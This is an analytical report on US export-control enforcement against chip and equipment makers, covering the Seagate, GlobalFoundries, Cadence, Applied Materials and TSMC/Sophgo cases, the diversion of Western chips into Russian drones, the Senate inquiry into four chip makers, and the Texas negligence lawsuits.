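Seagate supplied Huawei with about 7.4 million drives worth $1.1 billion and approved more than $1 billion in temporary credit for the company. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) fined Seagate $300 million, to be paid over five years, and required audits. BIS also imposed, but suspended, a five-year denial order that would bar Seagate from taking part in exports under the Export Administration Regulations. The fine was more than twice BIS's estimate of Seagate's net profit on the sales (BIS, 2023).

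Seagate knew who its customer was but misunderstood the law. The rule requires knowledge only that a listed Huawei company is a party to the deal. Seagate should have reread the rule when its rivals withdrew and again when its supplier sent a letter. A chip designer faces the same rule with less information, because its foundry owns the machines that determine whether the rule applies.

### An error in a foundry's database

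GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, often sends finished wafers directly to the packager its customer chooses. In early 2020 a Chinese customer chose SJ Semiconductor, which was not blacklisted at the time. The order system listed the customer as the "ship to" party and SJ Semiconductor only in the address field. GlobalFoundries' software screened only the "sold to" and "ship to" parties, so it never checked the packager's name.

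In December 2020 the US government put SJ Semiconductor, a chip packager, on the Entity List because of its affiliation with SMIC, China's leading foundry. GlobalFoundries was sending wafers to SJ Semiconductor for two customers, but had entered the packager correctly in its software for only one of them. The software blocked that customer's shipments until a licence arrived. GlobalFoundries sent the other customer's wafers without a licence for more than a year.

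BIS's *Proposed Charging Letter* (2024) lists 74 unlicensed shipments of wafers by GlobalFoundries, worth a total of $17.1 million. GlobalFoundries was liable because it exported the wafers, even though the customer already owned them. BIS did not allege that GlobalFoundries knew of the error, and the charge did not require knowledge.

The maximum civil penalty for each of GlobalFoundries' 74 shipments was the higher of a fixed amount, then $364,992, and twice the value of the goods. The fixed amount was higher for 51 shipments, and the maximum for all 74 was about $48.5 million. The company paid $500,000, about 1 per cent of that. BIS attributed the reduction to its voluntary disclosure, cooperation and remedial measures.

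Better data entry would have prevented these shipments, but it would not help a foundry whose customer is secretly ordering for someone else. That is the issue in the investigation of TSMC over a chip found in a Huawei processor.

### A military university under another name

China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) reports to the country's Central Military Commission. The United States blacklisted it in February 2015 for using American components in supercomputers that it believed were used for nuclear weapons research. Cadence's export control officer told staff about the listing the same day, but the company's Chinese subsidiary kept supplying a customer called Central South CAD Center (CSCC), an alias of the university.

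Checking the list would not have flagged CSCC, because BIS added that name only in 2022. But BIS's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* describes many other warning signs. CSCC's recorded address, 54 Beiya Road, did not exist, while 54 Deya Road was on the university's campus. Its representatives used university email addresses. Cadence's technicians installed equipment on the campus, and one called it a "military based campus". In April 2020, a credit manager reported that there was nothing about CSCC in English and that a colleague had found nothing in Chinese. Cadence then exported another $15.6 million in goods to CSCC.

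Some employees in China hid the connection from the company's compliance staff. The Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million* reports that in 2015 the head of sales in China told colleagues to use the name CSCC in English and the university's name only in Chinese characters. In 2019 an employee had a colleague recall a weekly email and resend it without its reference to the People's Liberation Army.

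Cadence's American lawyers found the signs in September 2020, when they introduced stricter checks, and stopped the sales. Cadence then agreed to transfer CSCC's contracts to Phytium, a Chinese chip designer that shared staff with CSCC. Although Phytium was not yet on the Entity List, moving the software and designs to it still broke General Prohibition Ten, because Cadence had reason to know the original exports were unlawful.

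BIS charged 57 of the 61 violations as acting with knowledge. Crowell & Moring's *Joint Criminal and Civil Export Controls Enforcement* contrasts this with the more common charge of engaging in prohibited conduct, which GlobalFoundries faced. BIS's order also refers to "awareness of circumstances that should have prompted further due diligence". This wording is close to the "reasonable person" standard that BIS proposed in 2004 but did not adopt. It hardly mattered in Cadence's case because the evidence was so strong, but it could matter a great deal to a seller with one or two ambiguous warning signs in its files.

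Cadence also agreed to plead guilty to criminal conspiracy. The Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2025) treats the full value of the goods, $45.3 million, including hardware that Cadence had only lent, as the gain from the offence. The maximum fine was twice that, $90.6 million. Prosecutors reduced this by 20 per cent to $72.5 million and added forfeiture of the $45.3 million. They gave only partial credit for cooperation because Cadence had not volunteered relevant messages or interviews with certain employees in China. Cadence had also not voluntarily disclosed the sales. BIS imposed a civil penalty of $95.3 million, but each agency counted part of Cadence's payment to the other towards its own penalty, so Cadence owed about $140.6 million in total.

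### Machines for SMIC by way of Korea

On 25 September 2020, BIS informed Applied Materials by letter that it needed a licence to supply SMIC with certain goods, including ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into silicon to change its electrical properties. In December, BIS put SMIC on the Entity List. Applied Materials had been making the implanters' main modules in Gloucester, Massachusetts, and shipping them directly to China.

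Applied Materials had been preparing another route since the spring. Workers in Gloucester would start building each machine, and the company would send it with the remaining parts to its Korean subsidiary, which would finish it, test it and ship it to SMIC. The day after the letter, a manager told employees to go into "hyper drive" on Korea. The company also applied for licences, but it feared that SMIC would turn to foreign competitors during the wait. Losing SMIC entirely would have cost the company more than $1 billion a year.

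Applied Materials' trade staff believed that the work in Korea "substantially transformed" the machines and so took them outside American export law. BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* explains that this test comes from customs law and is not in the EAR. The company's software blocked shipments to SMIC, but staff manually overrode the blocks whenever a shipment satisfied their mistaken checklist.

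BIS held that the machines were still American because production of each had begun in the United States for an order from SMIC and nearly all the parts came from there. The allowance for a minimal share of American parts, usually up to 25 per cent of the value, applies only to foreign-made goods. BIS did not object to the enclosures and loading equipment that Applied Materials produced in Asia and sent from Singapore for the same machines. A company can therefore sometimes lawfully produce abroad for a listed customer, but BIS did not specify how much of the work or material must be foreign.

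The case covered 54 shipments and two attempted shipments, together worth $126.25 million. The 2026 settlement set the penalty at twice that, $252.5 million, which is the legal maximum. BIS also required two audits and suspended a three-year denial order. BIS says the compliance employees and senior executives responsible no longer work for Applied Materials. TrendForce, citing Reuters, reports that the company said the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission had closed their investigations without action. BIS described the company's view of the law as a misunderstanding, which would have made a wilful violation hard to prove.

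### How the penalties compare

| Seller and buyer | Sales ($ million) | Penalty ($ million) | Penalty as a share of sales | Main circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate, Huawei (2023) | 1,104.7 | 300 | 27% | misread a new rule |
| GlobalFoundries, SJ Semiconductor (2024) | 17.1 | 0.5 | 3% | data error, voluntary disclosure |
| Cadence, NUDT (2025) | 45.3 | 140.6 (civil and criminal) | 310% | knowledge and concealment |
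| Applied Materials, SMIC (2026) | 126.3 | 252.5 | 200% | misread the law after a direct warning |

Under its penalty guidelines, BIS sets a starting penalty based on whether the violation was egregious and whether the company disclosed it voluntarily. In an egregious case, the starting penalty can be as high as the legal maximum, or half that if the company disclosed the violation. BIS then adjusts the penalty for factors such as the company's cooperation and the quality of its compliance programme.

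GlobalFoundries had an innocent explanation and also disclosed its violations voluntarily, so its case cannot show how much each helped. Fines after voluntary disclosure are rare. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke counts GlobalFoundries among a small group of exceptions, which tend to involve high-priority national security matters. Another is Exyte, which builds chip factories and was charged by BIS even though it had disclosed violations involving uncontrolled EAR99 goods and a listed Chinese company. Arnold & Porter (2026) says that Exyte paid less than the $5.7 million maximum and that disclosure probably helped it avoid a denial of export privileges. A chip maker that discovers a sale to a listed company can expect disclosure to reduce the penalty, but not necessarily to prevent one.

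It is harder to explain why Applied Materials paid twice the value of its sales and Seagate about a quarter. Both misread the law and kept a valuable customer as a result. Seagate's shipments were almost nine times as large as Applied Materials', so scale is a weak explanation for the difference, though Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions and trade risks, points to it. Applied Materials had received a letter from BIS about its customer and had created a production route for that customer alone, which probably counted against it. The size of Seagate's sales may even have helped it, since the maximum penalty would have been about $2.2 billion. BIS has also changed leadership since 2023, and its new head called for penalties strong enough to deter violations when the Cadence settlement was announced (BIS, 2025).

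A fine of twice the sales deters more than a fine of twice the profit. By a rough calculation, if the fine is twice the sales, an unlawful sale loses money on average once the chance of detection is more than half the profit margin, or 15 per cent for a product with a 30 per cent margin. If the fine is about twice the profit, as in Seagate's case, the chance has to be about one in two. This leaves out legal costs and the threat of a denial order. With about 90 per cent of its revenue coming from abroad, Applied Materials must have taken that threat more seriously than a fine of about 1 per cent of its annual revenue.

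### Companies that are not on the list

SMIC also had affiliates that were not on the Entity List, and Applied Materials continued to supply them. BIS mentioned those sales in its order but did not charge them as violations. A listing covered a company's branch offices but not a subsidiary that was a separate legal entity, a rule that DLA Piper's *Expansion of end-user controls to cover affiliates* (2025) calls the "legally distinct" standard. BIS therefore had to add subsidiaries by name. It had listed more than 100 Huawei entities by August 2019 and more than 150 by the end of 2020.

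In September 2025, BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* changed the standard by automatically extending the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50 per cent owned by one or more listed companies. Indirect ownership counts, as do smaller stakes that add up to 50 per cent.

Suppose a listed company, A, owns 60 per cent of a holding company in Hong Kong. The holding company owns 30 per cent of a server buyer in Singapore, and a second listed company, B, owns another 20 per cent. Neither the holding company nor the buyer is on the list.

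1. A owns more than half of the holding company, so the restrictions cover the holding company too.
2. The holding company's entire 30 per cent stake in the buyer now counts, although A's economic share of the buyer is only 18 per cent (60 per cent of 30).
3. Together with B's 20 per cent, this makes 50 per cent, and the seller needs a licence to supply the buyer.

Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026) explains that the strictest requirements of any listed owner then apply, even if that owner has the smaller stake. If B is subject to a foreign direct product rule, so is the Singapore buyer. But if A reduces its stake in the holding company to 49 per cent, the holding company is no longer covered and its 30 per cent stake in the buyer no longer counts. That leaves only B's 20 per cent, so the buyer is outside the rule.

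The rule is not currently in force. BIS (2025) suspended it for one year in November 2025, as part of a trade truce in which China suspended its export restrictions on rare earth minerals. The two governments extended the truce in September 2026, and BIS extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) points out that BIS has not changed the text and that the requirements will return after that date unless the agency acts again.

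Sellers may still have some duties while the rule is suspended. The rule added a red flag for cases where a seller knows that a listed company owns part of the buyer but not how much. The seller must then find out or apply for a licence. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) advises that this duty still applies. That reading could be disputed, because the suspension also amends the part of the regulations that contains the red flags.

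### Is it worth tracing ownership?

The main argument for an ownership rule is that companies can easily evade a check of names. Kelley Drye's *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) notes that some listed companies have formed affiliates to trade without using their listed names. An ownership rule would cover a listed company's new subsidiary as soon as it was formed.

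However, the 50 per cent test would have made little difference in these four cases. Huawei, SMIC and SJ Semiconductor were already on the list under their own names. CSCC was another name for the university, and a credit team that could find no information about CSCC was unlikely to have found a list of its shareholders. The test also ignores control. A blacklisted company can appoint a firm's directors while owning 49 per cent of it, or have a trusted employee hold the shares. Cadence's technicians could see that they were on the university's campus, and this kind of evidence is more useful against a disguised buyer than a register of owners.

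The rule would burden exporters of every kind. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) explains that the government's combined list of restricted parties would no longer be complete, so companies would have to check who owns their foreign customers as well as the customers' names. Private companies do not always publish their shareholders, and ownership changes. An honest search might not protect a seller, since GlobalFoundries was liable for shipments it did not know were unlawful.

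A maker of restricted AI chips already bears much of the cost of checking ownership, because the chip rules make it check its buyers' parent companies and the owners of a foreign data centre's customers. The affiliates rule would add most to the controls on products outside the chip limits, such as many gaming cards. A listed company's subsidiary can buy these today without a licence, which is a real gap. For a manufacturer of cheap components with thousands of foreign customers, the same checks would cost far more relative to each sale and would rarely find a listed owner.

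## Ordinary chips in Russian weapons and the distributors that resold them

The maker of an ordinary chip often has no contact with its end user, whereas Cadence and Applied Materials dealt directly with the Chinese organisations they supplied. Since Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, investigators have found thousands of American electronic parts in Russian missiles and drones, including chips that keep time, regulate voltage or process navigation signals. These chips are far below any AI performance limit. Many cost no more than a few dollars, and distributors sell them in huge numbers.

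Many of these chips need an export licence for Russia but not for most other countries. A distributor can therefore lawfully sell a box of them to a trader in Turkey or Hong Kong if it has no reason to suspect anything, and the violation occurs when the trader sends the box on to Russia. Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, told the Kyiv Independent that the parts usually pass through three or four intermediaries, and he did not accuse the manufacturers of supplying Russia directly (*Freshly made European, American components found in Russian drones attacking Ukraine*, 2026).

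### What investigators found in the wreckage

*The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, includes three early counts. They come from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, the KSE Institute at the Kyiv School of Economics, and Ukraine's anti-corruption agency. *Russia's newest strike drones still depend on Western technology* (Shumlianskyi, 2026) gives figures for two jet-powered drones, and *Most of the foreign components of the new Russian Gerani-5* (UA.News, 2026) covers a smaller variant of one of them.

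| Count | Foreign parts | American parts |
|---|---|---|
| RUSI, August 2022 | 450 | 318 (71%) |
| KSE Institute, June 2023 | 1,057 | about two thirds |
| Anti-corruption agency, cited in February 2024 | 2,797 | 2,007 (72%) |
| One Geran-4 drone, August 2026 | 98 | 76 (78%) |
| One Geran-5 drone, September 2026 | 115 | 81 (70%) |
| One Geran-5 of the K5-K variant, autumn 2026 | 93 | 52 (56%) |

RUSI found more parts from Texas Instruments and Analog Devices than from any other American companies. Intel and AMD were also in its top ten. Hunterbrook's *How Western Tech Powers Russia's War Against Ukrainian Civilians* cites a study of the Su-35S fighter that identified 891 components from 138 companies, with Murata of Japan slightly ahead of Texas Instruments and Analog Devices.

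Ukraine's Prosecutor General now has a catalogue of more than 16,000 foreign parts. The total is higher than RUSI's 450 mostly because people have taken apart more wrecks, so it doesn't show that Russia uses more foreign parts than before. The American share is more informative and has stayed near 70 per cent in most of these counts. The older Geran-2 drone is an exception. By May 2026, Chinese parts made up 65 per cent of its foreign electronics, according to Shumlianskyi.

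Some of the parts are very new. Twelve parts in the Geran-4 had readable date codes, seven from 2026, three from 2025 and two from 2024. A diode with the markings of the American company Vishay had the code 2607, meaning the seventh week of 2026, and Ukrainian forces shot the drone down that August. The undated parts could be older, but Russia is clearly not relying only on pre-war stock.

Using customs data, the KSE Institute found that Russia imported $1.04 billion of "battlefield goods" a month before the sanctions and $565 million a month in the six months after them. From January to October 2023, the monthly average rose back to $932 million, about 10 per cent below the level before the sanctions. If traders charged Russia more for the risk, the quantity of goods fell by more than that.

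Vlasiuk roughly estimated that Russia received 2.2 million foreign electronic components in 2025, according to the Kyiv Independent's *American, European microchips found in Russia's latest missile-like drone* (2026). This may be too low. Russia built nearly 3,000 Geran drones a month that year, and La Nouvelle Tribune's *Geran-4* (2026) reports that investigators identified 45 foreign parts in a Geran-3. If every Geran contained that many, those drones alone would have needed about 1.6 million.

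### The shared list of priority goods

BIS, the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom keep a common list of goods that Russia seeks for its weapons. It began with 38 customs codes in July 2023, and BIS's *Common High Priority Items List (CHPL)* (2024) has 50. The first tier consists of four codes for integrated circuits, which Russia needs for precision-guided weapons and cannot easily make itself. The second covers certain capacitors, radio equipment and navigation devices. Lower tiers include transistors, ball bearings and machine tools.

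The list uses the six-digit codes that customs officers in most countries already record, so investigators can search trade data for companies that ship these goods to Russia. Export control categories such as 3A090 do not appear in foreign customs records. But customs codes do not indicate performance. The 50 codes cover everything from EAR99 parts to advanced AI chips, and most of the trade in them is civilian.

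This kind of search can also miss chips that enter Russia inside other products. Shumlianskyi reports that a Chinese manufacturer makes flight computers specifically for the Russian drone factory at Alabuga, with Western-made components already on the boards.

### What the Senate asked four chip makers

In September 2023 the Senate subcommittee began an inquiry into AMD, Analog Devices, Intel and Texas Instruments. It asked the companies how they complied with export rules and how they had responded to reports of their chips in Russian weapons. It also requested their export figures from 2021 on for Russia and ten countries that investigators had linked to resale.

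In 2023, the four companies together exported more than 550 times as many units to Kazakhstan as in 2021. Their exports to Armenia rose nearly twelvefold, and those to Turkey more than doubled. These increases are hard to explain without the war, but they probably account for few of the chips that reached Russia. Hong Kong and China, the main sources of Russia's chips, bought far more from the four companies than any of these countries did, and their purchases fell over the same period. A manufacturer looking for a sudden jump in orders would have noticed Kazakhstan but missed the larger route through Hong Kong and China.

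In early 2024, BIS gave each of the four companies customs data on suspicious traders and asked it to compare them with its sales records. All four found buyers in their distribution chains that posed a risk of diversion, and took steps to end sales to them. AMD then ran its own search with commercial software and found 11 more. The subcommittee concluded that the companies could have done this earlier, since the KSE Institute had based its June 2023 report on similar data. Several banks contacted the institute after that report, but no chip maker did.

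The subcommittee wanted chip makers to check their distributors as thoroughly as banks check for money laundering. The comparison is only partly fair, because a bank sees every payment through its accounts, while a chip maker sees only its own sale and whatever the distributor reports about the resale. To learn more about resales, a manufacturer can use contracts to require its authorised distributors, the companies it appoints to sell its products, to hand over point-of-sale data and submit to audits.

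None of the four chip makers audited every distributor's export controls each year. Texas Instruments and Intel did not routinely audit distributors for this purpose, though Intel said its commercial audits included export compliance. AMD and Analog Devices covered export controls in all their distributor audits but did not audit every distributor each year. An AMD audit official told the subcommittee's staff that such audits were "not difficult".

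In July 2023 an informant sent Texas Instruments the names of part families and companies, with photographs of boxes said to be bound for Russia. The buyer was a customer of Texas Instruments' largest distributor. Texas Instruments investigated, and both companies blocked the customer. But Texas Instruments did not audit the distributor, so it did not find out whether the distributor's checks had failed for other buyers.

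Controls on direct sales had gaps too. Buyers on Texas Instruments' website ticked a box to confirm that the chips were not for military use, but apparently did not have to name the user. When BIS asked about purchases by someone it suspected of supplying Russia, the company could offer only those confirmations. Analog Devices had gone further, stopping sales to brokers and resellers after reviewing its compliance programme. A new team there blocked $66 million of sales in its 2023 financial year.

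Senator Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chairman, said at a September 2024 hearing that manufacturers were "objectively and consciously failing" to keep their technology from Russia (Defense One, 2024). The report has strong evidence that checks were slow and incomplete, but weaker evidence on what yearly audits would have prevented, because it does not trace any chip from a poorly audited distributor to a weapon. BIS recommends annual audits, but skipping one is not in itself a violation. The staff suggest that a company may break the law if it keeps supplying a distributor with inadequate controls, though that would depend on what the company knew about the distributor.

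According to Fortune (2024), a second subcommittee report that December called the Commerce Department's efforts "inadequate" and said they needed more money.

### What BIS asked of sellers

BIS started by recommending in October 2023 that exporters of the most important goods obtain signed certificates from buyers outside the group of countries with similar controls on Russia (Trade Compliance Resource Hub, 2023). A certificate makes it harder for a buyer to claim ignorance later, but a front company will sign one as readily as an honest customer.

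From March 2024, BIS therefore began to tell sellers whom it suspected. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Suggests Exporters Use New Screening Database to Minimize Russia Risks* (2024) puts the number of foreign suppliers in its letters at 700. Guidance from BIS (2024) describes four kinds of notice and what each requires:

- A supplier list names companies that appear to be sending priority goods to Russia. The seller must look for red flags in any deal with them, even if it has never dealt with them before.
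- A Project Guardian request asks the seller to watch for a particular buyer or product inquiry, hold the order and call BIS.
- A red-flag letter warns that an existing customer may have unlawfully passed on the same type of product. The usual duty to resolve a red flag then applies.
- An "is informed" letter imposes a licence requirement, as the letters about Nvidia's H20 did.

BIS equates a red-flag letter with knowledge of a high probability that a violation may occur, so a seller that has received one would have difficulty denying that it knew of the risk. If the seller ships without resolving the doubt, BIS will treat the warning as an aggravating factor. BIS also encourages sellers of priority goods to check every party against the Trade Integrity Project, a free British database of companies that have shipped such goods to Russia. A new front company will not appear in the database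 until its first shipments show up in trade data.

Penalties have been small. YAC News' *U.S. chips made in 2026 found in Russian attack drone* (2026), citing the law firm Gibson Dunn, counts six corporate penalties since January 2025 over exports to Russia, totaling $5.6 million. Applied Materials alone paid 45 times as much over its sales to SMIC.

### What the markings on a chip can show

Conflict Armament Research, an organisation that documents captured weapons, sends manufacturers "trace requests" that list the markings on recovered parts and ask where the parts went. How much a manufacturer can answer depends on the marking.

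A part number identifies the product, which may have millions of copies. A date code narrows this to a week or so of production. A lot code identifies a production batch, which the manufacturer may be able to match with shipments. Small chips often have no serial number, so they usually cannot be traced individually.

Suppose a manufacturer makes a lot of 20,000 chips and sends all of them to one distributor. The lot code on a chip from a drone identifies that distributor. If the distributor sold the lot to 40 customers and recorded lot codes with each sale, investigators have 40 leads. If it kept no such records, or if three distributors shared the lot, investigators have far more. They cannot tell from the code which customer resold the chip outside authorised channels, or who bought it after that. They need several chips from different lots so they can look for a customer who bought from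 all of them.

The date of manufacture also matters, because a chip made in 2019 might have reached Russia lawfully before the 2022 restrictions, while one made in 2026 could not have. According to *Росія не може виробляти сучасні дрони без іноземних технологій* (Моримух, 2026), Russia makes chips harder to trace by burning off factory markings with lasers.

Some of the parts may also be counterfeit. Most of the Ukrainian attributions rely on markings, and anyone can print a well-known company's name on a chip or relabel an old part. A manufacturer could check whether a lot code exists and belongs to that product. The table is therefore best read as counting parts that bear American companies' marks, though fakes seem unlikely to explain a pattern this consistent.

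The Senate inquiry found that manufacturers often did not help Conflict Armament Research trace chips found in Russian weapons. AMD took three to four months to answer, but supplied manufacturing dates and, when it had them, the distributor and intended user. Intel took one to 14 months, and in one case it referred investigators who asked about its distributors to the list on its public website. Texas Instruments had received more than 100 requests since August 2022 and had not provided any findings by July 2024. Analog Devices had received 20 requests and had not engaged with them by March 2024. It said it made contact in July, after learning that the organisation was a trusted partner of the American government.

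### The Texas lawsuits

In December 2025, Ukrainian victims of Russian attacks filed lawsuits in Texas against Texas Instruments, Intel, AMD and Mouser Electronics, a Texas-based distributor. The lawsuits concern five attacks between 2023 and 2025, according to Kyiv Post's *'Willful Ignorance'*. A federal court in Dallas is hearing them together.

The plaintiffs allege negligence, so they do not have to show that any company intended to arm Russia. They argue that the companies had a duty to take reasonable care, knew or should have known that resellers were supplying Russia, and failed to screen their distributors properly. In one complaint, quoted by The Texas Lawbook, plaintiffs accuse the companies of "willful ignorance".

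*Tech Companies Make Their Case for Dismissing Ukrainian Tort Lawsuits* (Curriden, 2026) reports the companies' main arguments at a hearing in May: that the plaintiffs had not linked the chips in the specific weapons to any misconduct, that federal export law leaves no room for a state negligence claim, and that the two-year time limit had passed. The companies also argued that Russia had obtained many parts lawfully before 2022, as RBC-Ukraine's *"Кровавые чипы" в ракетах РФ* explains. The plaintiffs answered that war suspends the time limit and that they learned where the chips came from only in September 2024.

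They also compared the case to the opioid crisis, in which companies faced claims for ignoring warning signs about buyers. The comparison fits the warning signs better than the product, because an opioid can harm the person who takes it, while a timing chip is harmless until someone builds it into a weapon and fires it.

Judge Sidney Fitzwater dismissed the claims on 1 July 2026. He rejected the argument about federal law but found that the plaintiffs had not adequately alleged that the companies' conduct caused the injuries (Curriden, *Judge: Ukrainian Plaintiffs Failed to Plead Causation Against TI, Tech Firms*, 2026). He let them try again (Brewer, *Ukrainian Civilian Suit Against Semiconductor Cos. Dismissed*, 2026). In August, the companies asked him to dismiss the new version as well. At a hearing on 6 November, he seemed doubtful and asked what duty Texas law imposed (Brewer, *Judge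 Doubts Ukrainians Can Tie Semiconductors To Strikes*, 2026).

The case could fail on the question of duty, however good or bad the companies' compliance programmes were. Export law requires a seller to resolve red flags, but that does not necessarily mean the seller owes a duty of care to a stranger whom a foreign army attacks years later. Causation is a practical problem as well as a legal one, because the sales records that might link a lot code to a careless sale belong to the defendants and their distributors. Plaintiffs in American courts usually get such records only after their claims survive a motion to dismiss.

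### How AI chips differ

An AI chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, so its seller can afford to investigate the buyer. Russia's imports of priority goods from January to October 2023 came to $8.8 billion in more than 800,000 transactions, an average of at most about $11,000 each. A $200 check would cost nearly 2 per cent of the value of an average transaction, but less than a tenth of a per cent of the price of a $250,000 AI server. A cheap chip may also be resold several times, and each sale would need another check.

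Diverted ordinary chips are easy to hide because so many are traded. At 76 American parts per drone, building 3,000 drones a month would take about 228,000 parts, a tiny amount compared with the $349 billion of semiconductors that China imported in 2023. Training a large AI model, by contrast, requires thousands of expensive chips in one place, with a building and an electricity supply large enough for them. Smugglers also divert AI servers through resellers, but there are fewer large buyers to examine.

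Old stock is also less of a problem with AI chips, which fall behind newer models within a few years. A ten-year-old controller can still steer a drone, so ordinary chips from warehouses and scrapped equipment remain useful to Russia. AI chips are also harder to counterfeit, because a standard test will show that a fake H100 is too slow. Nvidia and its server makers can realistically keep a record of each unit and its first buyer, while a maker of one-dollar chips can usually get nothing more detailed than the distributor's sales records.

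## TSMC, Sophgo and the chip found in a Huawei processor

Nvidia can record who bought each of its chips, but a foundry knows only the designer that placed the order. If that designer is secretly buying for a blacklisted company, the foundry can ship millions of dies with no errors in its paperwork. TSMC seems to have supplied Huawei in this way until October 2024. This case is the main reason American rules now require foundries to assume that an advanced chip is restricted until a trusted party vouches for it.

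### From Huawei's orders to Sophgo's

Huawei sells AI processors under the name Ascend. TSMC made the first Ascend 910, released in 2019, on a 7-nanometre process. "7-nanometre" is a trade name for a manufacturing generation, and smaller numbers mean more tightly packed transistors. In May 2020 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that foreign foundries made to Huawei's designs. TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders and says it has shipped nothing to the company since mid-September 2020.

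Huawei later released a successor, the Ascend 910B. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to see how and where they were made, opened a 910B and found a die from TSMC. Most analysts had assumed that SMIC made the chip, because SMIC had its own 7-nanometre process. TechInsights told TSMC before publishing. TSMC informed the US Commerce Department and stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the die.

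Sophgo is affiliated with Bitmain, which makes cryptocurrency mining machines. Sophgo denied any direct or indirect business with Huawei and said it had sent TSMC a detailed report to prove this. Huawei said it had not used TSMC to make chips since the 2020 rule took effect. How the dies got from Sophgo's order into Huawei's processors is still not publicly known.

In November 2024, according to Reuters, the Commerce Department ordered TSMC by letter to stop shipping AI chips of 7 nanometres or below to Chinese customers. In January 2025 BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List. According to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025), BIS listed 16 companies at once, on the grounds that they had helped develop advanced chips that further China's weapons and surveillance programmes. Two were in Singapore. That same month the South China Morning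 Post reported that TSMC had also cut off PowerAIR, a Singaporean customer, over a suspected link to Huawei.

### How many dies Huawei obtained

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, published the lowest of the three main estimates in March 2025. Government officials had told it that TSMC made more than 2 million 910B dies and that Huawei had all of them. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, told Reuters that TSMC had made nearly 3 million dies matching Sophgo's design, but the report did not include a calculation. SemiAnalysis also estimated about 2.9 million dies and put Huawei's purchases through Sophgo at roughly $500 million.

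The $500 million allows a rough check of the two estimates. At an assumed $10,000 a wafer, it would buy 50,000 wafers. The 910B's processor die reportedly measures about 665 square millimetres, so about 80 fit on a wafer, which gives 4 million dies before defects. Half would have to work to reach 2 million, and nearly three quarters to reach 2.9 million. Both rates are plausible for a die that large, so the check supports the order of magnitude but doesn't show which estimate is closer.

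Huawei's next processor, the Ascend 910C, combines two of these dies in one package. The Center for Strategic and International Studies heard from industry sources that about a quarter of the 910Cs failed during packaging. At that rate, 2 million dies would yield about 750,000 working processors.

TechInsights took apart several 910Cs in 2025 and again found dies from TSMC, along with older high-bandwidth memory from Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea. TSMC replied that the die seemed to be the one TechInsights had examined in 2024, which it had since stopped making. If so, Huawei was using stockpiled dies. The halt in October 2024 ended the supply, but by then Huawei had enough dies to build its best AI processors for at least another year.

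### The investigation

In April 2025 Reuters reported that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more, according to a Dutch summary of the story by Tweakers. That sum fits SemiAnalysis's estimate of $500 million in transactions, since the maximum civil penalty is twice their value.

By early December 2026, neither BIS nor TSMC had announced a settlement, a charge or the end of the investigation. It is probably still open, though BIS can close a case privately with a warning letter. The government generally has five years from each violation to seek a civil penalty, so the deadline for any violation in TSMC's 2023 and 2024 shipments would fall in 2028 or 2029.

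BIS could argue that TSMC supplied a listed company. That argument depends on whether TSMC knew, or had reason to know, that Huawei was behind the order. BIS could also argue, regardless of Huawei's role, that TSMC made a restricted chip for a company headquartered in China. Published figures give the 910B about 320 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a TPP of 5,120 (320 × 16), above the limit of 4,800. Heim similarly told Reuters that TSMC should not have made an AI design for a Chinese company at all.

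This second argument is weaker for dies shipped before November 2023. Until then, the rules restricted a chip only if it also had fast links to other chips, and the 910B's links are reportedly below the old limit of 600 GB/s. The argument seems strong for later shipments, and TSMC's position would resemble that of GlobalFoundries, which was liable for its shipments to a listed packager even though it did not know of its mistake. TSMC reported the matter before it became public, and if BIS accepts that as voluntary disclosure, the starting point for a penalty could fall by half.

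TSMC said in its annual report for 2024 that a foundry's place in the supply chain limits what it can know about the later use and users of its chips, so it cannot fully ensure that nobody diverts them. This is fair as a general description, but it is a weaker answer to the charge that the chip was too powerful for the customer TSMC knew it had.

### What a foundry can learn from a design file

The designer's layout file describes the shapes on each layer of the chip, so the foundry can determine the die's exact area from it. The foundry can also see the large blocks of repeated circuits found in AI processors, and an engineer can often recognise the connections for HBM. The file does not directly show peak performance, which depends on the number of calculating units and the clock speed, which the designer usually sets only after testing finished chips.

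In the preamble to its January 2025 foundry rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) says that some contracts may prohibit a foundry from analysing a customer's confidential design, and accepts that judging performance from a design file can be difficult. It therefore preferred two facts that are easier to verify. The foundry always knows which process it used, and it can work with the packager to establish the number of transistors in the finished product.

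Neither fact identifies the real customer. A chip's layout is the same whoever ordered it. A foundry has to learn about the customer from ordinary commercial evidence, such as who owns the designer, who pays, whose engineers answer technical questions, where the wafers go and whether the order makes sense for that business.

TSMC had some of this evidence. Sophgo was known for fairly small processors for tasks such as video analysis, but if SemiAnalysis is right, it was buying half a billion dollars' worth of some of the largest dies a foundry can print. However, Bitmain had bought mining chips from TSMC in large volumes for years, so a big order from its affiliate may have looked less strange then than it does now.

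In 2023, BIS had also told foundries that a product with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM was a warning sign. Sophgo's 665-square-millimetre die could fall on either side of that transistor threshold, depending on its density. Nvidia's A100, made on the same generation of TSMC's process, has about 66 million transistors per square millimetre. At that density, Sophgo's die would hold about 44 billion, which is under the threshold. At the process's maximum density of about 91 million, it could hold 61 billion. BIS later acknowledged that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could exceed the performance limits, and that the warning sign did not help a foundry that received an order for one.

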